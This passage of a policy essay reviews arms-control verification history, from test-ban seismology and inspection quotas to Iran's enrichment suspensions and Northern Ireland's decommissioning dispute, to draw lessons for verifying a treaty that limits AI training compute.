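where *m* is magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which this formula puts at 19 kilotons. Later measurements in Nevada gave *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, which lowers the figure to about ten. At the main Soviet test site the relation was *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, and the same magnitude corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons. An apparently equal limit would therefore have let the United States test devices about four times as powerful as the Soviet Union could. Differences in algorithms could skew a compute threshold in the same way.

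The first-motion method failed too, because background noise often hid which way the ground had moved first. Seismologists could instead tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing the waves that travel through the Earth's interior with those that spread along its surface. Explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes whose interior waves are the same size. Several seismologists noticed this in the early 1960s, too late to affect the talks. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that the US government wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales calculate that the 1958 network, which nobody built, would have done about ten times better than that standard.

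Some of this progress came from the argument over Latter's theory. Before 1960, the United States spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. The panel that reviewed the theory recommended about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and Congress provided funds on that scale. But the greatest improvements came from monitoring the hundreds of underground tests that the eventual treaty allowed. This may be a difficulty for AI verifiers, because the best data on forbidden training runs would come from the runs that an agreement is meant to prevent.

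### Three inspections or seven

While the diplomats argued, all three nuclear powers had stopped testing. Nobody carried out inspections during the halt. It ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests with a series it had obviously been preparing for some time. An American panel concluded that much of the preliminary research had taken place during the halt. The American laboratories, by contrast, had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation for a test. A freeze on large training runs would have a similar weakness if it left each side free to prepare its next run.

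By then the United States had stopped asking to inspect every suspicious event and instead proposed a quota, usually 20 visits a year to Soviet territory. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace this figure to the idea of sampling 20% of unidentified events, while Richards and Zavales say the share in the 1960 proposal was probably 30%. The Soviet Union usually offered three visits a year, then withdrew that offer in late 1961.

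The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived the talks, but a misunderstanding soon damaged them. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviet side concluded that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December to accept the "offer", but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

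American and Soviet officials held ten private meetings in January 1963, with the British joining partway through. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the Soviet side handed over a list of 73 permanent seismic stations, and that each side gave the other noise measurements for possible automatic stations. The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections, but the Soviet Union held to two or three. The United States also wanted seven automatic stations on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union would accept three.

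Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, complained that the talks had not satisfactorily answered the question "the number of what?" In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963), the American delegate finally explained what the seven inspections would involve. The country requesting an inspection would choose the seismic event, using data from at least four stations. Inspectors could search an ellipse of 500 square kilometres on the ground, from low-flying aircraft and below the surface. Each team would have 20 to 28 members, of whom fourteen would be technical experts from the other nuclear side and the rest would come from countries outside both alliances. The host could send an equal number of observers and exclude a sensitive defence site. If it excluded a site, the inspecting side could cancel the visit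 without using up its quota, and abuse of the exclusion would be grounds for leaving the treaty. The Soviet Union had not replied to any of these proposals.

An illustration with invented numbers shows what was at stake in the choice between three and seven. Suppose that 100 tremors go unexplained in a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. The chance that three visits all miss is

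(95/100) × (94/99) × (93/98) ≈ 0.86,

so three visits reach at least one test site with a chance of 14%. Seven visits raise the chance to 31%, and 20 raise it to 68%. If a cheat forfeits its gain when caught, a 31% chance of detection deters a government that would lose a little over twice what it hoped to gain. A 14% chance deters only one that would lose about six times as much.

Real inspectors would do better than chance by choosing the most suspicious events. But they might visit the site of a test and find nothing, because the debris would be deep underground. If they found proof at only half the test sites they visited, seven random visits would have about a 16% chance of exposing a test.

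The estimated number of unexplained tremors was also falling. Earlier estimates of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. Better data cut the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40, and the Americans now expected only 10 to 15 of these to remain unidentified. Three visits would have covered 20% to 30% of them, the share Washington had once thought enough to deter cheating. This comparison is not quite fair to the Americans, who had dropped the 4.75 threshold in 1962 and now had to consider smaller tremors as well. But the correction hurt their credibility. Romania's delegate quoted American politicians' own admissions of a "monumental error" and argued that Washington had presented a political demand as a scientific one.

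In Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would not accept a single inspection. According to Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev explained that a cat might promise to eat only mice but would take the bacon as soon as nobody was looking. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman's model centres on this fear.

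The three governments signed a treaty on 5 August that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It contained no verification provisions, because each government could watch for those tests from outside the others' territory. Over the next three decades, nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Better seismology might not have saved the full ban, because bad estimates gave its opponents an argument but they had other reasons too. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections, but Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a full ban even with a number Moscow accepted. Kennedy thought that Khrushchev's real problem was China, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer*.

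### Trial networks and the comprehensive test ban

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva took up a Swedish proposal and created a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Its mandate excluded any judgement on whether the system would be good enough to verify a test ban. From 1958 on, governments had asked scientists what a network could detect, then treated the answer as settling whether the remaining doubt was acceptable, which is a political question. The new group could work on detection while governments still disagreed about how much doubt to accept.

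The Group of Scientific Experts ran its first large trial in 1984, when 37 countries shared seismic measurements from about 75 stations for two months. In a second trial in 1991, participants exchanged full recordings of ground movement. A third began in January 1995 with a prototype of the data centre that a treaty would need. Negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban had begun a year earlier, and the United Nations adopted the treaty text in September 1996.

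Negotiators could therefore start from equipment and procedures that many countries had already used together. But the trials did not bring about the negotiations, which opened only after the group had worked for almost 18 years. The end of the Cold War and the testing halts that Russia, France and the United States had announced by 1992 probably mattered more.

The treaty's monitoring system has 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that supply it on request. Other sensors detect sound in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive material. Richards and Zavales estimated that the primary network could detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, which corresponds to a yield well below one kiloton under either of the later formulas. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

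The treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named states must all ratify it. Eight had not done so in early 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. Sensors and data centres can run without a binding treaty, but no state can yet demand an on-site inspection under this one, sixty years after the argument over whether to allow three or seven.

### Chemical and biological weapons

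Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments tested declarations and site access rather than sensors. In September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union, which held the largest chemical arsenals, agreed to exchange data on their stocks and let each other visit some of the sites. They exchanged general figures that December. They planned to exchange detailed data and carry out trial inspections before negotiators settled the treaty's text, but this second stage came only in 1994, a year after governments had begun signing the convention. American officials doubted that Russia's figures were complete. The exchange began to make disclosure a habit, but it did not establish whether the data were accurate.

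Before the Chemical Weapons Convention was agreed, several governments rehearsed inspections at their own chemical plants and reported the results to the Geneva conference that was negotiating it. Britain also practised challenge inspections, which are visits demanded on suspicion, at its own military sites to learn whether a base could satisfy an inspector without exposing unrelated secrets. Its experience helped to shape managed access, which the convention adopted. Under managed access, a host may shroud equipment or restrict where inspectors go but must still try to answer the inspectors' concerns. The convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997.

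Rehearsals of this kind are a good way for a host to learn how much an inspection would disrupt its work and which secrets it could expose. They are weaker evidence of whether inspectors would detect violations, because the hosts were cooperating and had no hidden weapons to protect. Similarly, a practice inspection of its own data centre could show an AI company which records expose trade secrets and how long work stops, but not whether inspectors would find a training run that someone had spent a year concealing.

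Experts also studied verification for biological weapons before governments tried to negotiate it, but the negotiations failed. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no verification system. In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts examined 21 possible measures, from declarations to inspections, and reported that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995 and collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk.

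The measures the experts listed did not change the fact that a small laboratory can grow a dangerous organism in equipment that also makes vaccines. Chemical inspectors, by contrast, had declared stocks to count and large plants to visit. The failure shows that nearly a decade of expert study and negotiation can leave the main objection unresolved. It does not show that a biological protocol was technically impossible, because a change of administration in Washington may also have contributed.

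### The case for an incomplete system

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses the nuclear record to recommend building an initial, incomplete verification system for AI early, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they want to. Baker reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. In each group, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure and had replaced a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

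Baker argues that a weak first system creates legal authority and lets governments learn at low stakes that a method is tolerable. He also wants researchers to develop ways of checking AI chips that protect users' data at an acceptable cost. He thinks that with both preparations, the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so governments could conceivably disclose the locations of data centres. Baker concedes that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority when he wrote and would probably accept only less costly verification for it.

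The historical pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Strong systems may have followed weak ones because governments became more willing over time, in which case the weak systems were a result of growing trust and not its cause. Studying systems that states adopted also leaves out most of the proposals that led nowhere, and a record with no *known* failures may still include violations that nobody found. Two episodes point the other way. The 1963 treaty was incomplete, and by ending most of the fallout it removed much of the public pressure for a full test ban, which took another 33 years to negotiate. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were checking its declared sites. Governments strengthened the inspection system considerably, but only after it had given them false reassurance.

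These cases support a narrower version of the advice. Early technical work is most useful when it gathers data that negotiators would otherwise have to guess at; the experts of 1958 had data from only one explosion. An early system also needs a published account of what it cannot detect, so that nobody mistakes a lack of detections for compliance.

Daley later developed the idea, using as his test case a pact that would set no cap on capability. He regards it as a weaker bargain than a cap, but a useful one. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for managed access when they did not match. He borrows methods from arms control but not its strategic logic, because some nuclear agreements rested on rough parity and a shared vulnerability that an AI race may not provide. Baker's later study with Kulp and colleagues (2025) relies less on the chips themselves.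 It adds separate monitoring devices and information from staff, including whistleblowers, so that one method can catch what another misses. Many of the technologies involved had not yet been built or stress-tested.

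## Nuclear talks that began with preconditions

During the test-ban talks, governments argued over whether a halt in testing or a system of controls should come first. Western governments faced a similar choice when they tried to stop Iran from enriching uranium. They could demand a halt before talks, during talks or only in a final agreement, and between 2003 and 2015 they tried all three.

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Iran enriches uranium by feeding a gas, uranium hexafluoride, through fast-spinning centrifuges connected in groups called cascades. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so other governments watched how many centrifuges Iran had and how much enriched gas it had stored.

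### Iran's suspension, 2003 to 2005

In September 2003 the IAEA's board called on Iran to suspend enrichment while inspectors investigated about two decades of undeclared nuclear work. Iran had barely started enriching and was finishing a cascade of 164 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site. It shut the cascade down in November after talks with Britain, France and Germany.

The parties then spent a year arguing about what Iran had agreed to suspend, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). (Under the NPT, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections.) In November 2003 Iran told the agency that it would not produce feed material for enrichment. In spring 2004 it announced tests at a plant that makes this material. The agency replied that tests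 on that scale would amount to producing feed material, and Iran said it had never promised not to produce any. Iran also agreed in February 2004 to stop making centrifuge parts, but three private companies kept making them because of contract disputes.

Inspectors could check the parts of the suspension that both sides understood in the same way. They visited the pilot plant at Natanz every month, reviewed camera records and examined the seals on equipment to confirm that Iran had not restarted the centrifuge cascade. In June 2004, after the board had criticised gaps in the suspension, Iran announced that it would resume making and assembling centrifuges. The operators removed the seals with no inspectors present. By October Iran had assembled 135 more rotors, the spinning parts of centrifuges, for a total of 1,274. The agency proposed sealing these too, but Iran did not accept, and the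 agency concluded that it could not monitor this work effectively.

A broader suspension began on 22 November 2004 under the Paris Agreement with the three European governments. It covered manufacture, assembly and all production of feed gas. *IAEA Supervising Iran's Nuclear Suspension* (Smith 2004) reported that inspectors would need days to confirm that Iran had complied. The Europeans offered economic and security cooperation in return, but MEMRI pointed out that they did not get the indefinite halt they had wanted. Iran called the suspension voluntary and maintained that it had a right to enrich.

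This disagreement about the final outcome ended the suspension. In March 2005 Iranian negotiators proposed running about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, as a step toward a much larger plant. The Europeans' offer that August would have required Iran to give up making its own nuclear fuel. Iran rejected it and restarted the plant that makes the gas used for enrichment, then told the IAEA that it would resume enrichment research on 9 January 2006.

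### Suspension as the price of talks

The United States had stayed out of the European talks. On 31 May 2006, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said it would join them as soon as Iran "fully and verifiably" suspended enrichment (*Statement by Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice*, 2006). Iran would have to give up its main bargaining chip before negotiations began, in return for American attendance and the prospect of economic benefits later. That summer, the UN Security Council made suspension a legal obligation and set a deadline of 31 August.

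Iran did not comply. At the deadline the IAEA (2006) reported that Iran was still testing centrifuges, including a 164-machine cascade. By November Iran had installed a second cascade of the same size, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006). On 31 May 2009 the IAEA (2009) counted 4,920 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz and another 2,301 installed. By then Iran had produced about 1,340 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, which includes Iran's estimate for the last six months.

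American officials made one exception in mid-2008, when a senior diplomat attended a meeting with Iran. In April 2009 the Obama administration said it would attend all future meetings. State Department officials told The Washington Times (2009) that they still wanted a suspension but would no longer make it a precondition. By then the demand had become harder to meet. Arms Control Today's *World Powers Invite Iran to Nuclear Talks* quotes an Iranian legislator who said suspension was no longer open for discussion, because Iran had mastered the whole process of making fuel.

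Dropping the precondition got the talks started but did not quickly produce a deal. *The Deal That Got Away* examines the first attempt, in October 2009, when negotiators discussed having Iran send most of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for research reactor fuel. Iran backed out, and negotiators then argued over scheduling and repeated fixed positions, according to The Iran Primer's *The Obama Administration*. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20%, a level that requires most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and it later opened a second enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow.

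### The standstill of November 2013

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Under the E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), Iran could keep enriching uranium to 5% and researching centrifuges. It agreed not to enrich above 5%, expand its enrichment capacity, open new enrichment sites, or install centrifuges except to replace existing ones with the same type. It also agreed to convert or dilute its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20%, and to stop work on the main components and fuel of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium.

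The six powers suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, gold and cars, and let Iran's remaining oil customers keep buying at existing levels. They also released some of the oil revenue that sanctions had frozen abroad. The main restrictions on oil and banking stayed in place, so Iran still had a reason to want a final agreement. The deal lasted six months and the parties could renew it by mutual consent. Either side could therefore return to its earlier policy without much loss if the talks failed.

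Just before the deal, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) listed 15,420 first-generation centrifuges and 1,008 of a more advanced type at the main Natanz plant, and 2,710 centrifuges at Fordow. About 10,000 of the first-generation machines were running, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran held 7,154 kg of gas enriched to 5% and about 196 kg enriched to 20%.

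The standstill took effect eight weeks after the parties agreed on it. By then Iran was running 54 cascades of first-generation machines at the main Natanz plant, up from 52 in November, and between late October and 20 January it produced another 37 kg of 20% gas. These figures come from the IAEA report in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2014). Iran stopped producing 20% gas on 20 January. Inspectors added surveillance to confirm that Iran fed no more than 54 of those cascades, and they could visit Natanz and Fordow daily to see camera records. They also had managed access to the workshops that made centrifuges, where a party planning a secret plant might have got its machines.

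By February the stock of gas enriched to 20% had fallen to 161 kg. The stock of gas enriched to 5% kept growing, and the IAEA (2014) put it at 8,290 kg that November, 16% more than a year earlier. The interim deal allowed this growth because it required Iran to convert new material only once a conversion line was ready. The freeze was limited, but unlike the 2003 suspension, it specified precisely what had to stop. An AI standstill that halted "frontier training" without defining the term would invite the same kind of dispute that Iran and the IAEA had over feed material.

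The negotiators renewed the interim deal until they reached a final agreement in July 2015, which they described as building on the interim one (text reposted in Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, 2015). Iran would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it would keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. In return, it got relief from most nuclear sanctions. The standstill probably helped by preventing Iran from gaining bargaining power through delay, and it gave each government evidence that the other would carry out a smaller deal. But the standstill alone cannot have been enough, since the broader suspension of 2004 also ran during talks and led to no agreement.

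### Iran after the agreement

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year, including the 3.67% enrichment ceiling, according to Vindobona's *IAEA Urges Iran* (2025). In November 2020 the IAEA (2020) found 5,060 first-generation centrifuges still in use, but Iran had just added 174 advanced ones. By 2023 Iran was refusing the daily access and the continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges that the agreement had provided for, according to the IAEA (2023).

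Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the current war, which began in February 2026. Inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant since that war began. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported in November that the IAEA could not locate or verify 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. These weights count only the uranium, while the earlier figures count the whole gas, which is about two thirds uranium by weight, so the larger stock exceeds that of 2013. The smaller stock is enriched to 60%, where Iran had previously stopped at 20%. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) cautions that the 440.9 kg is an estimate for 13 June 2025, not a current inventory, and that the lack of inspections is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. Inspectors were due to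 see a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but the attacks prevented the visit. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reported that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026.

Iran now sets its own preconditions. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, who proposes "gradual, technical steps" instead. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whether or not the accusation is fair, attacks have twice followed IAEA findings,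 so Iran has an obvious reason to fear inspectors in the way Coe and Vaynman describe.

### North Korea's two declarations

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material only in May 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and wiped laboratory surfaces to collect particles. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can estimate when someone last purified a sample. The results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared.

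Chemical analysis showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites and refused. When the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal in June. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors record where each rod had been. Inspectors could have used those positions to work out how long the fuel had been in use, and so whether it had secretly replaced an earlier load.

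The United States then agreed to a freeze of the programme before questions about its past were resolved. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, it was to receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and eventually two power reactors that were harder to use for weapons. It did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities until it was due to receive the key nuclear parts of those reactors. The freeze at the declared plants held for eight years, then collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea never resolved the questions about 1992.

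In October 2007, after a new round of talks among six countries, North Korea promised a "complete and correct" declaration by the end of the year. It handed over more than 18,000 pages of operating records in May 2008 and delivered the declaration in June, six months late. The declaration concentrated on plutonium. The United States began removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism but held back the final step until the two sides agreed on how to verify the declaration.

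The 2007 promise had left those methods open, and North Korea regarded the delay as a new condition. It stopped disabling its plutonium facilities and began restoring them. American negotiators returned from Pyongyang in October and said North Korea had given assurances, some only orally, on sampling and site visits. The United States then took North Korea off the list. In November North Korea denied that it had agreed to sampling. Talks on a written protocol failed in December, and in 2009 North Korea expelled inspectors and tested a second nuclear device. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

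Each government had reason to fear going first. The United States risked rewarding a declaration it could not check, while North Korea risked exposing more of its programme and then being told it had not disclosed enough. Trying to agree on inspection methods before the declaration would not have removed either fear, but it would have revealed the parties' disagreement earlier.

### South Africa's disarmament before accession

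South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme. Technicians took the weapons apart in secret during 1990 and 1991. In July 1991 South Africa joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, and in October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. De Klerk did not disclose the weapons programme until March 1993.

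The inspectors therefore had to investigate weapons that no longer existed. They compared the inventory with years of operating records from the enrichment plant and interviewed staff. After de Klerk's announcement, they compared the amount of uranium each weapon had contained with the amount the technicians had recovered. South Africa let them visit places that were not on its declared list. Officials had destroyed the weapon designs, but enough records survived for the IAEA to report in 1993 that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete or that the programme was continuing.

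The treaty itself required South Africa to disarm, since a state could join on these terms only if it had no nuclear weapons. Nobody negotiated a reward for disarming. The United States lifted many of its sanctions on the day South Africa joined, but the law imposing them made relief depend on reforms to apartheid. South Africa also had its own reasons to disarm: Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and a transfer of power at home was approaching. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence that other governments would disarm before joining an agreement.

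### Proving that nothing is missing

Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct by counting the material it lists, but counting can't prove that the list is complete. To check for missing material, they try to work out how much the country could have made and compare that with what it declared.

Suppose an enrichment plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kg of uranium-235. Nearly all of the uranium leaves the plant as waste. If the waste contains 0.30% uranium-235 on average, it holds about 300 kg, so the enriched product must hold about 411 kg. If the true average is 0.27%, the waste holds only 270 kg and the product 441 kg. So an error of 0.03 percentage points in the average could leave 30 kg of uranium-235 unaccounted for, more than the 25 kg in highly enriched uranium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

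The same arithmetic applies to chips. At the rate used in the draft AI treaty, 100,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in two years. If an inspector can account for 99% of those operations, the remaining 1% could be a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, sixty times the treaty's ceiling.

South Africa could narrow such gaps because it kept detailed records and wanted inspectors to succeed. Iran's history of concealment made the job slower. In 2004 the IAEA had accounted for all of Iran's declared material but could not yet conclude that Iran had nothing undeclared. Its inspectors had taken samples at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran where Iran had demolished every building. They found no nuclear material, but the IAEA warned that the demolition would have made any traces very hard to detect. A demand for a complete declaration before talks may therefore require inspectors to reach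 a conclusion that takes years of access, even when the government is honest.

### Pressure or wasted years

The cases differ in what the demanding side wanted and what it was prepared to give.

| Case | Demand and timing | Who checked | What the other side gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2003–05 | Suspend enrichment during talks | IAEA | Talks and offers of cooperation |
| Iran, 2006–09 | Suspend before full talks | IAEA, which reported non-compliance | A promise to attend, with benefits later |
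| Iran, 2013–15 | Stop expansion during talks | IAEA, with daily access | Limited, reversible sanctions relief |
| North Korea, 1992–94 | Complete declaration after joining the NPT | IAEA | Nothing specific; later, oil and promised reactors for a freeze |
| North Korea, 2007–08 | Declaration, then verification, between stages of talks | No agreed verification of the declaration | Fuel aid and removal from the terrorism list |
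| South Africa, 1990–93 | Disarm before joining the NPT, declare afterwards | IAEA, after dismantlement | No negotiated payment |

Critics of preconditions point to the growth in Iran's centrifuges, from a few hundred in late 2006 to more than 7,000 in 2009, when the United States was abandoning its demand that Iran suspend enrichment before talks. In an AFP report reposted by DefenceTalk, Karim Sadjadpour of the Carnegie Endowment called the change in US policy a "concession to reality", because Iran had been willing to endure sanctions rather than suspend. According to Arms Control Today, an Iranian negotiator said in 2012 that his country's nuclear advances had made the powers respect it. He had an interest in saying so, but if other governments believe him, they may expand a disputed programme before they negotiate.

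The opposite view is that Iran compromised because years of pressure had made its policy hard to sustain. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) published an argument for continuing to demand suspension, backed by stronger sanctions and a more attractive offer. Sanctions later cut Iran's oil exports by more than half, and relief from them was the main thing the powers could offer in 2013. This view supports sanctions better than it supports refusing to talk, since a government can do either without the other. But the two are hard to separate completely, because the Security Council's legal demand for suspension justified many of the sanctions and remained in force until the 2015 agreement replaced it.

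The centrifuge counts do not show that the precondition caused the growth. Iran installed a little over 200 centrifuges a month on average between November 2006 and May 2009, and about as many between May 2009 and November 2013, when the precondition no longer applied. Growth stopped only under the interim deal. Earlier talks might have produced such a deal when Iran had far fewer centrifuges, or they might have failed, as the fuel swap did.

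Too much changed in Iran's case to tell which of these readings is right. By 2013 Iran had elected Hassan Rouhani, who had led its negotiations during the first suspension. Sanctions were much harsher, and Iran's capacity was much larger. The six powers had also accepted that a final agreement would include some enrichment, which the Europeans had refused in 2005. That concession may have mattered more than the timing of any halt. The North Korean and South African cases do not settle the question either, because North Korea already had a disputed stock of plutonium and South Africa had decided to disarm for its own reasons.

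The verdict also depends on when one makes it. In 2016 Iran was keeping to the agreement, and supporters of pressure could claim success. By late 2026 the agreement had collapsed and the IAEA could not say where the uranium was. But this followed an American withdrawal and two military campaigns, so the outcome does not show whether the talks should have started sooner.

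## Peace processes and the demand to disarm first

Governments trying to end civil wars can demand a concession before talks, during them or at the end, the same choice that divided the powers over Iran. A rebel group risks more by conceding first than a state does, because a state that suspends enrichment still has an army, while a rebel group that gives up its guns may have nothing left to bargain with. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), Barbara Walter reported that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20% of civil wars did. She attributed much of the difference to disarmament, because rebels have to give up their weapons before anyone can guarantee that the government will honor the agreement.

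Northern Ireland has one of the fullest public records of a dispute over demands to disarm first. A conflict that began in the late 1960s over whether the region should remain in the United Kingdom killed about 3,500 people. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was allied with the political party Sinn Féin, fought for a united Ireland. Loyalist armed groups fought to keep the region British, and unionist parties pursued the same goal politically. The IRA announced a ceasefire on 31 August 1994 and the loyalists followed in October, according to Melaugh's chronology in *The Irish Peace Process*.

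### The third Washington condition

On 7 March 1995 Sir Patrick Mayhew, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, gave a speech in Washington that set three conditions for full negotiations with Sinn Féin. According to *Washington 3* (McKittrick, 1995), republicans had to show that they were willing in principle to disarm, had to reach an understanding on how to do it, and then had to carry out "the actual decommissioning of some arms", meaning their verified disposal. People soon called the last condition Washington Three.

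The British and Irish governments disagreed about what a refusal to disarm would mean. British ministers believed Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, could deliver some weapons and had chosen not to. Irish ministers believed he could not, and that trying would split the republican movement and restart the violence. McKittrick thought the Irish government had judged republicans more accurately in the past. British security chiefs admitted they had expected a ceasefire to last perhaps three months.

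The demand was small in military terms, since the IRA could have handed over a few rifles with little effect on its strength. But many of its members would have seen any handover as surrender. In the bargaining model of preconditions, the side setting a condition can estimate how hard it is for the other side to meet it. In this case the difficulty had little to do with the number of weapons, and the British and Irish governments could not agree on how great it was.

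The parties also argued over whether the condition was new. Its supporters said everyone had known about it before the ceasefires. Its opponents said nobody had seriously pressed it until months afterwards, and that the ceasefires would not have happened if anyone had. North Korea later made a similar complaint about the verification of its nuclear declaration.

The British government held its position all year. In December Mayhew told the House of Commons that he could see no other way to build the necessary confidence (Hansard, 1995).

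### The Mitchell report

In November 1995 the two governments appointed George Mitchell, a former US senator, Harri Holkeri, a former prime minister of Finland, and John de Chastelain, a Canadian general, as advisers. They asked the three men to suggest a way to dispose of the weapons and to report whether the armed groups were committed to disposal. The British prime minister, John Major, told the Commons that the advisers would not be asked to question Washington Three, because timing was a matter for governments (Hansard, 1995).

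The three men addressed the timing anyway. In its report of January 1996, the International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996) concluded that the armed groups would not give up any weapons before all-party talks. Politicians close to the groups on both sides had said so unanimously. Most other witnesses agreed, including many who wanted an early handover. The report suggested that the groups dispose of some weapons while the talks went on, and it proposed that every party joining the talks commit itself to six principles:

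- to use only democratic and peaceful means of resolving political issues;
- to disarm all paramilitary organisations completely;
- to let an independent commission verify that disarmament to its own satisfaction;
- to renounce force, and the threat of force, as a way to influence the talks, and to oppose its use by others;
- to abide by any agreement reached, and to use only peaceful means of trying to change it;
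- to urge an end to "punishment" killings and beatings, and to take effective steps to prevent them.

These became known as the Mitchell principles. They required a pledge instead of a handover of weapons, and any party could make the pledge without looking defeated. A party that broke it could lose its seat at the talks, so making it was some evidence of sincerity. The third principle also committed every party to independent verification before anyone had designed the process. North Korea and the United States had no such commitment in place when North Korea promised in 2007 to declare its nuclear programs.

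The report's guidelines on method tried to make disposal tolerable for the groups. They could hand over their weapons, reveal where they were, leave them somewhere for collection, or destroy them while the commission checked. The process was to "suggest neither victory nor defeat". An amnesty would cover possession of the weapons, and the police could not test them for forensic evidence, which might have linked their owners to particular murders. This addressed the transparency-security trade-off by limiting what the state could learn, or at least use, from compliance. An AI company might want similar protection if it feared inspectors would find unrelated offences, such as the use of pirated books in its training data.

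Major accepted the six principles but did not drop his condition. He pointed out that the report had found the groups unwilling to disarm, not unable. He said talks could begin if the groups started to disarm or if Northern Ireland elected the parties that would negotiate (Hansard (1996)). John Hume, who led the main moderate nationalist party, replied that the report had not recommended an election, and accused Major of wasting 17 months. The next day, ten months after Washington Three, Mayhew confirmed that no group had yet given up any weapons (Hansard (1996)).

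### The London bomb and Sinn Féin's entry

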